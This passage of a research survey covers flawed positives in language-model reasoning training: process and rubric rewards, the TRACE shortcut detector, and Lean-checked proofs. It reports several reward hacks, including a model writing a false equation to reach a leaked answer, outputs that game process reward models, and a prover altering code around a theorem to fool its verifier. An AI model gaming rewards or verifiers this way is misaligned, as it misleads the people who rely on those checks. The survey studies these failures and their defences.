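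The table shows how often the models found a valid path. The caves are open layouts that neither group had seen in training.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | Same kind | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Corridors without loops | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Same kind | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
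| Randomly placed walls | Caves | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a trace can improve accuracy without meaning what a reader would take it to mean, and that enforcing valid traces is unnecessary if accuracy is the only goal.

They then trained the models further with GRPO, rewarding only correct paths. A program checked every step of every trace, so these results don't depend on a judge model. For the model trained on correct traces of corridor mazes, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the share of its correct answers with valid traces stayed at 97% to 98%. For the model trained on correct traces of mazes with random walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

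Multiplying these figures gives the share of test problems with both a correct path and a valid trace, which fell from about 46% to 39%. The share fell on all five kinds of maze tested. By the standard of *Correlated Proxies*, this is reward hacking if the designer wants both a correct path and a valid trace. The result is stricter than judge-based studies of mathematics could give, but the check is also strict because one illegal search operation invalidates a whole trace.

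### Why the content can still matter

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, a later study by some of the same researchers, limits the maze result. It repeated the swap on synthetic school-maths problems and added a different kind of damage, shuffling only the tokens at the start of each training trace. Training used problems with up to 15 operations.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 |
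|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 21% of tokens shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 29% of tokens shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

The swapped traces were worse than no traces, and on longer problems they left the model close to the score of about 15% it would get by always answering zero. The shuffled traces helped even though none passed the validity check. However, they still contained the right names and numbers, followed by a readable ending, so they are evidence that a partly garbled trace can be useful, but not that a trace's content is irrelevant.

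*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains why some problems need a trace. A language model produces each token with one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. If it writes a token and reads it back, it can continue the calculation in the next pass. The paper proves that when a problem needs more sequential steps than a fixed number of passes can provide, replacing the trace with filler reduces accuracy to what the model could achieve without the trace. This holds however the model was trained.

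In one of their tests, small models had to find the result of a long sequence of operations with 60 possible outcomes. Models that wrote down each intermediate result solved every sequence length tested, up to 128. When the researchers replaced those results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing would give.

They also edited the finished traces of larger reasoning models and made the models answer immediately. Replacing the trace with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500 and, for Qwen3-32B, by 82 points on AIME 2024. Shuffling whole sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling individual tokens lowered it as much as removing the trace. Models trained with random rewards showed the same pattern. It is unknown how well the models can do on these benchmarks in a single pass, so some of the loss could come from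 giving a model text unlike its training data.

The maze result does not contradict the theorem. A swapped trace shouldn't carry intermediate results about the current maze, but it gives the model more text positions to compute over before it writes the path. The path is also many tokens long, so the model can keep computing as it writes. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that meaningless filler improved a large model's accuracy on some synthetic tasks, though by less than ordinary reasoning did. According to He and colleagues, filler helps only with work that the model can do in parallel.

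Their theorem also doesn't require a trace to be readable or faithful. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning tokens as storage for a computation that continues from one forward pass to the next. On that view, what the tokens store need not match what they mean in English.

### What a flawed trace is evidence of

A flawed positive can therefore indicate a bad computation or reveal little about how the model reached the answer. If the model does add the four sides, correcting that rule should improve its answers for other squares. If it recalled 16 and added the explanation afterwards, correcting the explanation may not change its accuracy. It may also have multiplied the sides internally and described the calculation badly, in which case it will get the next square right.

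When researchers directly change a model's decision, the model can write a bad explanation to fit the new one. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could often predict from a model's internal activity whether it would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Altering that activity reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model's written reasoning often justified the new decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reports that a model pushed towards a wrong answer may write false premises that support the answer, or true premises from which it doesn't follow.

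Removing flawed positives from the training data should improve accuracy where models use the faulty steps to reach their answers. Where they don't, removal mainly helps readers who would otherwise rely on a false explanation, and any later model that learns from those traces and does use the steps. Developers cannot tell these cases apart by counting flawed positives.

### Detecting shortcuts from early answers

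Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, look for answers that a model reached by exploiting a loophole without mentioning it. Their method, TRACE, assumes that a shortcut takes less work than solving the problem, so the model should be able to earn the reward after writing only a little of its reasoning. It works as follows:

1. Cut the reasoning at several percentages of its length and force an answer at each cut.
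2. Measure the average reward at each cut. For maths, this is the fraction of five sampled answers that the verifier accepts.
3. Plot the reward against the percentage kept and calculate the area under the curve.
4. Flag the solution if the area is greater than the average for the model before reinforcement learning.

Suppose the cuts are at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. A model that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which gives an area of 0.975. A model that works out the answer might earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, which gives an area of 0.275.

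Wang and colleagues planted loopholes and trained models to exploit them. In one maths experiment, they put the correct answer in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number. They identified hacking by changing the hint or removing the loophole and checking whether the model still succeeded.

One model had to count the ways to arrange seven books under certain restrictions, and its prompt included the correct answer, 48. Its trace gives 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48, but that product is 96. The model had seen the answer and wrote a false equation that led to it, so the flawed positive came from a shortcut that the equation concealed.

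For a 3-billion-parameter model with leaked maths answers, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the traces. On programming problems with leaked solutions, TRACE scored about 0.6, and a 32-billion-parameter model that read the traces scored below 0.1. When only some of the maths problems contained a loophole, TRACE still scored above 0.8. The planted loopholes were simple, and Wang and colleagues expect real ones to be subtler.

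A model may answer early because the question is easy, so an early answer does not prove cheating. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, answer before they had finished reasoning. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the models could often give their final answer near the start of the trace, well before the text revealed it. On harder science questions from GPQA-Diamond, early answers were much less accurate and improved as the reasoning continued. Wang and colleagues also warn that the TRACE score can rise when questions are easy to guess, as with multiple choice, or when a model habitually reasons for too long.

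Methods that read an answer from a model's internal activity also call for caution, because they may detect an option the model is about to mention rather than its final answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), readings taken just before a model mentioned an option it later rejected matched that option 79% of the time and the final answer only 30% of the time. One of the experiment's controls failed, so this finding is tentative.

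Among flawed positives, early answering should be best at detecting recalled answers, including those that Mang and colleagues found by asking for an answer without reasoning. It would miss a model that really calculates the area by adding four sides, because that model needs its trace to reach 16.

Training against the score could also make the score less useful. Wang and colleagues expect that a model penalized for early answers would learn to hide the shortcut until its reasoning was complete, though they did not test this. Yu and colleagues' reward for causal importance creates much the same pressure, since the reward is higher when the answer stays improbable until late in the trace. Sufficiency also rose in their experiments, which is some evidence against simple concealment, because a reader could not recover the answer from a trace that only withheld it.

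## Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

An outcome reward gives a flawed positive the same score as a sound solution, so several research groups have tried scoring the reasoning too. The usual tool is a process reward model, a neural network that reads a reasoning trace and scores each step or the trace as a whole. Some of these models output only a number, and others write a critique before giving a verdict. To train one, developers need examples of good and bad steps.

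### Where the step labels come from

People can label each step of a solution as correct or incorrect. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. A major mistake was a step that was incorrect, or one that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. The researchers counted every step before the mistake as correct and every step from there on as incorrect. They discarded about 20% of the data because some annotators often disagreed with others and some problems were ambiguous. That left 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

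*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) introduced a much larger set, PRM800K. PRM800K became the most widely used dataset of its kind, according to *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla et al., 2025), but it took 800,000 human labels to cover 12,000 problems.

Sampling continuations uses computation instead of annotators, but it measures how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, not whether the step is valid. The estimates are also noisy. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, followed one solution by Qwen3-14B in which an average step lowered the chance of success by about 5 percentage points. Detecting a change of that size reliably takes about 1,600 continuations before the step and 1,600 after it, or 17,600 across the 11 points in a ten-step solution. With 16 continuations at each point, they could distinguish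 only 2.3% to 24.0% of such changes from noise, depending on the model and benchmark.

A language model can also criticize the trace. Rahman and colleagues had Qwen3-32B check about 64,000 solutions 16 times each and took a majority vote on every step. The resulting labels matched the researchers' own on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter process reward model on the labels and tested how well it found the first wrong step in a solution. Its F1 score was 67.5, up from 63.9 with labels from a single check.

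Showing the checker the reference answer instead of taking a vote gave an F1 score of 66.4. Seeing the reference answer helped the checker overall, but it also led the checker to pass flawed steps when the final answer was right and reject sound steps when the final answer was wrong. This resembles the answer confirmation bias that Sun and colleagues found.

### Similar answers, different reasoning

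Uesato and colleagues used their labels in an early comparison of outcome and process supervision. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways. The most outcome-based method, as in STaR, fine-tuned the model on its own solutions that reached the correct answer. The simplest process-based method fine-tuned it on human-written solutions.

For each test problem, they sampled 96 solutions and chose one by majority vote on the final answer or with a reward model. They trained one reward model on the human step labels and another on outcomes alone, labelling every step correct if the final answer was right. Annotators then checked the reasoning in 200 correct answers from each system. The paper's "trace error" is the share of these correct answers with flawed reasoning.

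| Training | How the solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with correct answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
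| Own solutions chosen by the outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning with the step-trained reward model | Step-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the first two rows, the two kinds of supervision led to almost the same number of wrong answers, but the flawed share was much higher with outcome supervision. One flawed positive concerned a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly calculated 6 masks a day and 12 in two days, but wrote that "there are 2 days in a day".

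The shares judged flawed are imprecise because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough. Under the same two criteria, the 11.4% figure would be 4.8% and 18.0%. The small differences among the lowest figures are therefore not meaningful.

Unexpectedly, the outcome-trained reward model's scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with the outcome labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the final answer. Using the reward model to choose training solutions reduced the flawed share from 12.4% to 5.5% without step labels.

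They warn that this may not carry over to other tasks, because wrong steps in grade-school maths rarely lead to the right answer. On olympiad problems, where flawed positives are much more common, outcome labels are probably a poorer guide to the quality of each step.

### A rubric for each problem

Mang and colleagues designed a process reward specifically to catch flawed positives. Their rubric reward model scores a whole solution from 0 to 10 against a list of criteria written for that problem. They built it in three stages:

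1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, with criteria aimed at the kinds of flaw in their taxonomy. A rubric might require a solution to check that a denominator is not zero, or to prove a pattern instead of testing a few cases. It had to allow any valid method.
2. Gemini scored a varied set of solutions against the rubrics.
3. Qwen3-4B learned to predict those scores, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning.

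The finished scorer detected flawed positives with an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.38 for an existing 7-billion-parameter process reward model and 0.55 for a version of Qwen3-4B that had only a description of the flaws. However, 17.6% of the solutions the scorer gave full marks were flawed.

The researchers then trained two copies of Qwen3-4B with PPO on about 9,000 problems for 200 steps. One copy received the usual outcome reward, and the other received the rubric score instead. On AIME 2024, the rubric-trained copy had a Verified Pass@1024 of 62.6% (about 19 of the 30 problems), compared with 26.7% (about 8) for the outcome-trained copy. Its ordinary Pass@1024 was also higher, at 83.9% compared with 57.9%, so it found more correct answers as well as justifying more of them. On about a fifth of the problems, however, it still produced correct answers but no solution that the judge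 considered sound.

The mix of flaws also changed:

| Kind of flaw | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that do not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Mang and colleagues attribute the increase in harmless slips to longer, more detailed solutions, which leave more room for small mistakes. They argue that the model was not earning rewards just by writing more, because longer solutions were slightly less likely to pass verification (a correlation of −0.24). This is only partial evidence, because harder problems tend to need longer solutions. A more direct test would compare length with the rubric score among solutions to the same problem.

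A larger uncertainty is how much of the improvement came from Gemini. It is a far stronger model than Qwen3-4B, and it wrote the rubrics, scored the examples and judged the final results. The outcome-trained copy learned only from the reference answers, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of rubrics from the benefit of a stronger teacher. Human annotators checked Gemini's judgments and found that it did not favour the rubric-trained model, so bias in the final measurement is less of a concern.

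Mang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They argue that a rubric makes judging easier, lets people inspect the criteria and can be used with any judge. They considered having Gemini score solutions directly but estimated that scoring every step would take about 200 calls per problem, compared with one call to write a rubric. A test with fewer calls seems possible, because Gemini already scored whole solutions in the second stage. It could score the same solutions without the rubrics, and a second 4-billion-parameter scorer could learn from those scores.

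### Penalizing flawed positives

Ding and colleagues kept the answer check and added a penalty for correct answers with unsound reasoning. They used a smaller model, FAPO-GenRM-4B, to detect these answers. To train it, they collected solutions with correct answers and had Qwen3-32B find the first error in each, if there was one. They ran Qwen3-32B three times on each solution and kept only the solutions for which it gave the same result every time.

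A detector can also be right for the wrong reason, by guessing that a solution is flawed without finding the flaw. Its reward therefore depends partly on where it places the error:

$$R_{\text{detector}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{|\hat t - t^*|}{n} & \text{if it correctly calls the solution flawed} \\ 1 & \text{if it correctly calls the solution sound} \\ -1 & \text{if its verdict is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

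Here $t^*$ is the position of the first error, $\hat t$ is the position the detector predicts, and $n$ is the number of steps. If the first error is in step 4 of 10 and the detector predicts step 7, the reward is 0.7.

This training made the detector less likely to flag trivial faults. Precision rose from 69.4% to 87.5%, while recall fell from 97.9% to 91.4%. Its F1 score of 89.4 was slightly higher than its much larger teacher's. The reduction in false alarms matters because each one penalizes a sound solution. The model trained with reinforcement learning did worse when the researchers used the original Qwen3-4B as the detector.

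The model that solves the problems receives this reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{sound, with a correct answer} \\ 1-\lambda & \text{flawed positive} \\ -1 & \text{wrong answer.} \end{cases}$$

With the default λ = 1, a flawed positive earns 0. Whether that encourages or discourages it depends on the group's average reward. If α is the fraction of sound solutions and β is the fraction with wrong answers, the average reward is α − β. Flawed positives therefore have a negative advantage only when sound solutions outnumber wrong ones. For other values of λ, the condition is

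$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} > \frac{2}{\lambda} - 1.$$

These are the advantages in three groups of eight solutions to the square problem:

| Group | Sound | Flawed positive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sound, 1 flawed, 5 wrong | +1.60 | +0.44 | −0.73 |
| 5 sound, 1 flawed, 2 wrong | +0.73 | −0.44 | −1.60 |
| 6 sound, 2 flawed, none wrong | +0.58 | −1.73 | – |

In the first group, training still reinforces the perimeter solution, but less than it reinforces the sound ones. Every answer in the last group is correct, so an outcome reward would teach the model nothing, but the penalty still favours sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues' model had come to answer many training questions correctly every time.

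Ding and colleagues chose this schedule because they consider flawed positives useful early in training. Their own tests of λ give only limited support for waiting. With no penalty, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.1. With penalties that take effect when sound solutions are twice as common as wrong ones, equally common and half as common, it scored 34.6, 36.8 and 39.6. The earliest of the three switches worked best. (The formula gives λ = 2/3, 1 and 4/3 for these settings, although the paper's table lists different values for the first and last.)

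They also trained Qwen2.5-32B with and without the default penalty:

| Benchmark | Outcome reward | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| AMC | 85.0% | 91.6% |
| MATH | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 28.6% | 33.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% |

With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the flawed share fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2024, from 10.9% to 1.7% on AIME 2025 and from 45.7% to 42.0% on GPQA-Diamond. Qwen3-32B had also labelled the detector's training data, so these reductions could partly reflect a shift toward reasoning that Qwen3-32B is more likely to accept. Human graders also found fewer flawed answers, 15 of 60 correct answers before the penalty and 9 of 60 after it, but the samples are too small to establish the size of the effect. The accuracy gains don't depend on a judge, though some of them may come from what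 the detector learned from a newer model.

The detector added less than 20% to training time. It ran alongside the other parts of training, and its critiques stayed at about 3,000 to 4,000 tokens even when the solutions were much longer. Other designs add more time. *PRPO* (2026) reports that the average time per training step rose from 46.8 to 80.8, or by 73%, in an experiment that ran a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on eight data-centre processors.

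### How models exploit a process reward

The failures are clearest when a process reward is the only reward. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME problems using scores from existing process reward models. With one of them, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%.

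To see what the model had learned, they rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, but rephrasing lowered the trained model's score to 0.472. Wording alone accounted for about 43% of the gain. The rest of the gain survived rephrasing, but accuracy was so low that it can't have come mostly from sound reasoning either.

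When Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B provided the reward, the reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward was the lowest score given to any reasoning step, and a response with only this sentence contains no mistake that would lower it.

Using the lowest step score as the reward prevents a different exploit, in which the model pads its reasoning with trivial steps. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Their average is 0.67, but adding seven trivial steps that each score 1 raises it to 0.9. No added step can raise the lowest score above 0.2. An added step can lower it, though, so using the minimum rewards the model for writing as little as possible.

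These experiments used a small model on problems it could rarely solve, so there were few good solutions to reinforce. Training on a process reward alone can work better. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was on average 4 points more accurate when trained with such a reward than with one based on the true answers. A conventionally trained version of the same reward model was much easier to exploit, and training a 7-billion-parameter model with it collapsed within 50 steps. For another model, Qwen2.5-7B, both versions failed before training finished.

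Rahman and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without using the true answers. The process reward model wrote a critique of each step and then gave a final verdict, which served as the reward. Accuracy averaged 47.4% over six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for an outcome reward. A random reward left accuracy unchanged on the three benchmarks where they tested it, so not just any reward would have produced the improvement. As with the rubrics, though, the process reward model had learned from a stronger model, an advantage the outcome-trained model lacked.

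They had to block several exploits to get this result:

- Without strict formatting rules, the model appended an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The judge evaluated that problem and gave full marks, while test accuracy fell almost to zero.
- When part of the reward was the fraction of correct steps, the model split simple operations into many small steps.
- When the reward divided each step's score by the number of steps, the model put its whole solution into a single step.

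Ding and colleagues found a related problem with rewarding a model for the proportion of its steps that come before the first error. The model learned to write only the steps it was confident about and skip the others. Accuracy improved early in training and then stalled.

More generally, pressure on traces to satisfy a judge can make them look better without making the reasoning better.

### Better judges and incomplete rubrics

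A stronger judge is harder to exploit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer open-ended medical and science questions. A judge model rewarded each answer for meeting the criteria in a rubric. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured how often three leading models from 2025 and 2026 all disagreed with the judge about criteria it had newly marked as met.

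| Judge used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

When the model was trained with the weaker judge, its reward kept rising after its scores from the stronger judges had stopped improving. Both judges made similar mistakes. They often accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, and in 16.6% of the exploited cases they accepted a claim that lacked a rationale or qualification the criterion required.

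Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three leading models chose the trained model's answers over the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics partly caused this, because about 90% of their weight was for including something and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

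These tasks had no final answer to check, so the results may overstate the risk for mathematics. But a maths rubric could have the same weakness. If it rewards a solution for stating that *x* is not zero, a model may learn to state this even when it hasn't shown it.

The judge usually stays fixed while the model it judges changes. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that their scorer might undervalue valid methods the model develops during training. A judge can also be out of date from the start. Xiong and colleagues used an existing process reward model to choose among eight solutions from newer reasoning models. For Qwen3-14B, this gave an average accuracy of 54.6%, against 54.5% for a single attempt and 62.4% for a majority vote. The results for two other models were similar. In 2022, by contrast, choosing with a reward model worked much better than voting.

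To limit exploitation, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains against the same rubric twice, according to *RubricArmor* (2026). *Rubric Dropout* also monitors exploitation by scoring answers with both the training judge and a stronger one and tracking the gap between the two scores. *RubricArmor*'s own remedy is to repair faulty rubrics before training starts.

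Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are when it can't see the rubric. When this difference stops shrinking, the model has probably stopped improving. In all four of their main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of when the stronger judges' scores peaked.

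### Ways to combine the two signals

A developer can replace the outcome reward with a process reward or use both. Adding them is common. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) gives the formula from an earlier method:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} r_{\text{step},m} + (1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{correct}},$$

where *M* is the number of steps and λ sets the weight on the process score. Yu and colleagues' rewards for causal importance and sufficiency were also additions to the outcome reward.

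Another approach is gating, in which the process score counts only if the final answer is right. *StructReward* (2026) does this for problems that combine images and text. Apart from two smaller terms, a correct answer earns 0.25 plus up to 0.75 for the steps, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Filtering instead uses the process score to decide which solutions to train on. PROF, the method in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), removes solutions on which the process score and the answer check disagree.

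Suppose that a sound solution has an average step score of 0.9, a flawed positive 0.6 and a fluent solution with a wrong answer 0.8. The methods would treat them as follows:

| Method | Sound | Flawed positive | Fluent but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Replace | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Add, with λ = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Gate, with *StructReward*'s main weights | 0.925 | 0.7 | 0 |
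| Penalize, with FAPO's default | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Filter | kept | removed | removed |

Replacement ranks the wrong answer above the flawed positive. Addition avoids this here, but it still gives the wrong answer some credit for its style, and with λ = 0.9 the wrong answer would again rank higher. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that such bonuses can distort training. It adjusts the process scores of wrong solutions to average zero within each group, so better attempts still earn more than worse ones but wrong solutions get no net bonus.

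*Beyond Correctness* compared filtering, addition and ordinary GRPO. With addition, the model learned to write long, repetitive solutions that raised its average step score, and its accuracy fell below that of ordinary GRPO. Filtering gave higher accuracy than either throughout training, probably because the process score then affects only which solutions the model learns from, so padding a solution doesn't directly increase its reward. Filtering also doesn't train the model away from the flawed positives it removes.

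Rahman and colleagues compared four ways of using their judge's output, with no check against the true answer in any of them. These are average accuracies over three benchmarks:

- Using only the judge's final verdict gave 41.1%.
- Mixing the verdict with scores for individual steps, compared across all solutions to the problem, gave 41.2%.
- Adding the fraction of correct steps to the verdict gave the worst result, because the model split its steps.
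- Applying the verdict selectively gave 44.0%. Training reinforced only the correct steps of accepted solutions and penalized only the incorrect steps of rejected ones.

The selective method would no longer reinforce the false statement in the perimeter solution or penalize the valid steps of rejected solutions. It still depends on the judge labelling each step correctly, and it needed a penalty to stop the model from writing so many steps that the judge missed errors.

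Ding and colleagues compared their penalty with an outcome reward, and Mang and colleagues did the same for their rubric score. The two groups used different models, judges and training problems, so we can't tell from the size of the gains whether penalizing, replacing or filtering works best. A fair test would use the same judge and the same amount of computation for each method, then have people grade the reasoning.

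## Checks that unsound reasoning cannot easily pass

A process reward is only as reliable as the judge that reads the trace. Developers can also change the task or the verifier so that an output rarely passes unless its reasoning is sound. They can require formal proofs and check them with a program, train a model to grade whole proofs written in ordinary language, or choose problems and tests on which shortcuts fail.

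### Making the proof the output

Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and proving them. Its kernel, a small program at the core of the system, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and results already proved. A proof that n² + n is always even might look like this:

```
theorem sum_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n * n + n) := by
  have h : n * n + n = n * (n + 1) := by ring
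  rw [h]
  exact Nat.even_mul_succ_self n
```

The first line states the theorem for an arbitrary natural number n. The second states a factorization and proves it with `ring`, an automatic procedure for algebra. The third substitutes the factored form, and the fourth completes the proof by applying a library result that the product of two consecutive numbers is even.

A solution that generalizes from n = 1, 2 and 3 could prove those three cases in Lean, but Lean would reject it as a proof of the general claim because no step covers an arbitrary n. Lean would also reject the perimeter method as a general rule, because side × side = 4 × side is false for a side of 5.

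The simplest reward is 1 for a complete proof and 0 for anything else. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) also rewards individual tactics, which are commands such as `rw` and `exact`. Once one tactic fails, the method counts all later ones as failures too. Lean checks whether a tactic is valid, which sampled continuations cannot establish, but a valid tactic may still not help complete the proof.

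### How far formal proof reaches

Formal proof now extends to some of the hardest results in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

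They applied four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such announcements:

1. The formal statement expresses the intended theorem.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that exact statement.
4. The proof is valid according to the kernel and, ideally, independent checkers.

The same post describes Anthropic's 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile. Most proofs take far less computation to check. One recent kernel checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

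### Proofs of the wrong statement

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows the numbers to be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false and has no valid proof.

A misstatement that makes the problem easier does more harm in training. If a translation assumes both x > 0 and x < 0, any conclusion follows, and a model can earn the reward without solving the problem. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) finds that tools have made invalid syntax less of a problem, but changes of meaning and vacuous statements remain harder to remove.

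Reviewing a statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. Of 290 theorems OpenAI released with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

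*(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) proposes settling the Lean statements and definitions first, offering them for human review, and barring the model from changing them afterwards without another review. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalized research, warns that people still need to check whether its statements match the originals.

### Bad prose beside a valid proof

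Even when a formal proof proves the right statement, it doesn't validate the English argument that accompanies it. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1.

When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model found the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a proof that compiled. The Lean proof is valid, but the English solution is still a flawed positive.

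Bastounis and colleagues also compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its Lean version. For one estimate, the paper requires four additional derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean result requires five. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper's argument is wrong, but because of this mismatch, checking the Lean proof can't settle whether that step of the paper is right.

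### Gaps around the kernel

A training run needs software to extract the model's code, compile it and report the verdict. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, a weakness in this software allowed reward hacking. Their verifier compiled each proof and confirmed that the target theorem was unchanged, but left the model free to alter the code around it. The pass rate jumped at about step 80 of training. The developers added a check on the structure of the whole file and resumed from that step. They then tested both versions of the model on 1,024 training problems:

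| Checks passed | Original verifier, step 100 | Repaired verifier, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Code compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Theorem also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Whole file also free of cheating | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The model with the much higher apparent success rate produced far fewer real proofs. The repair didn't eliminate the problem, since about 29% of the second model's proofs that passed the first two checks failed the third.

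Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, found a similar gap when testing DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. Some of the model's outputs compiled and passed a text search for `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, but an audit of their axioms showed that they depended on it. With 128 attempts per problem, the audit removed 8 successes from ordinary sampling and 19 from a tree search.

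The kernel can have bugs as well. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that exploited a kernel bug. It claimed to refute the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about number sequences. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the false proof also passed an outdated version of an independent checker, which had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

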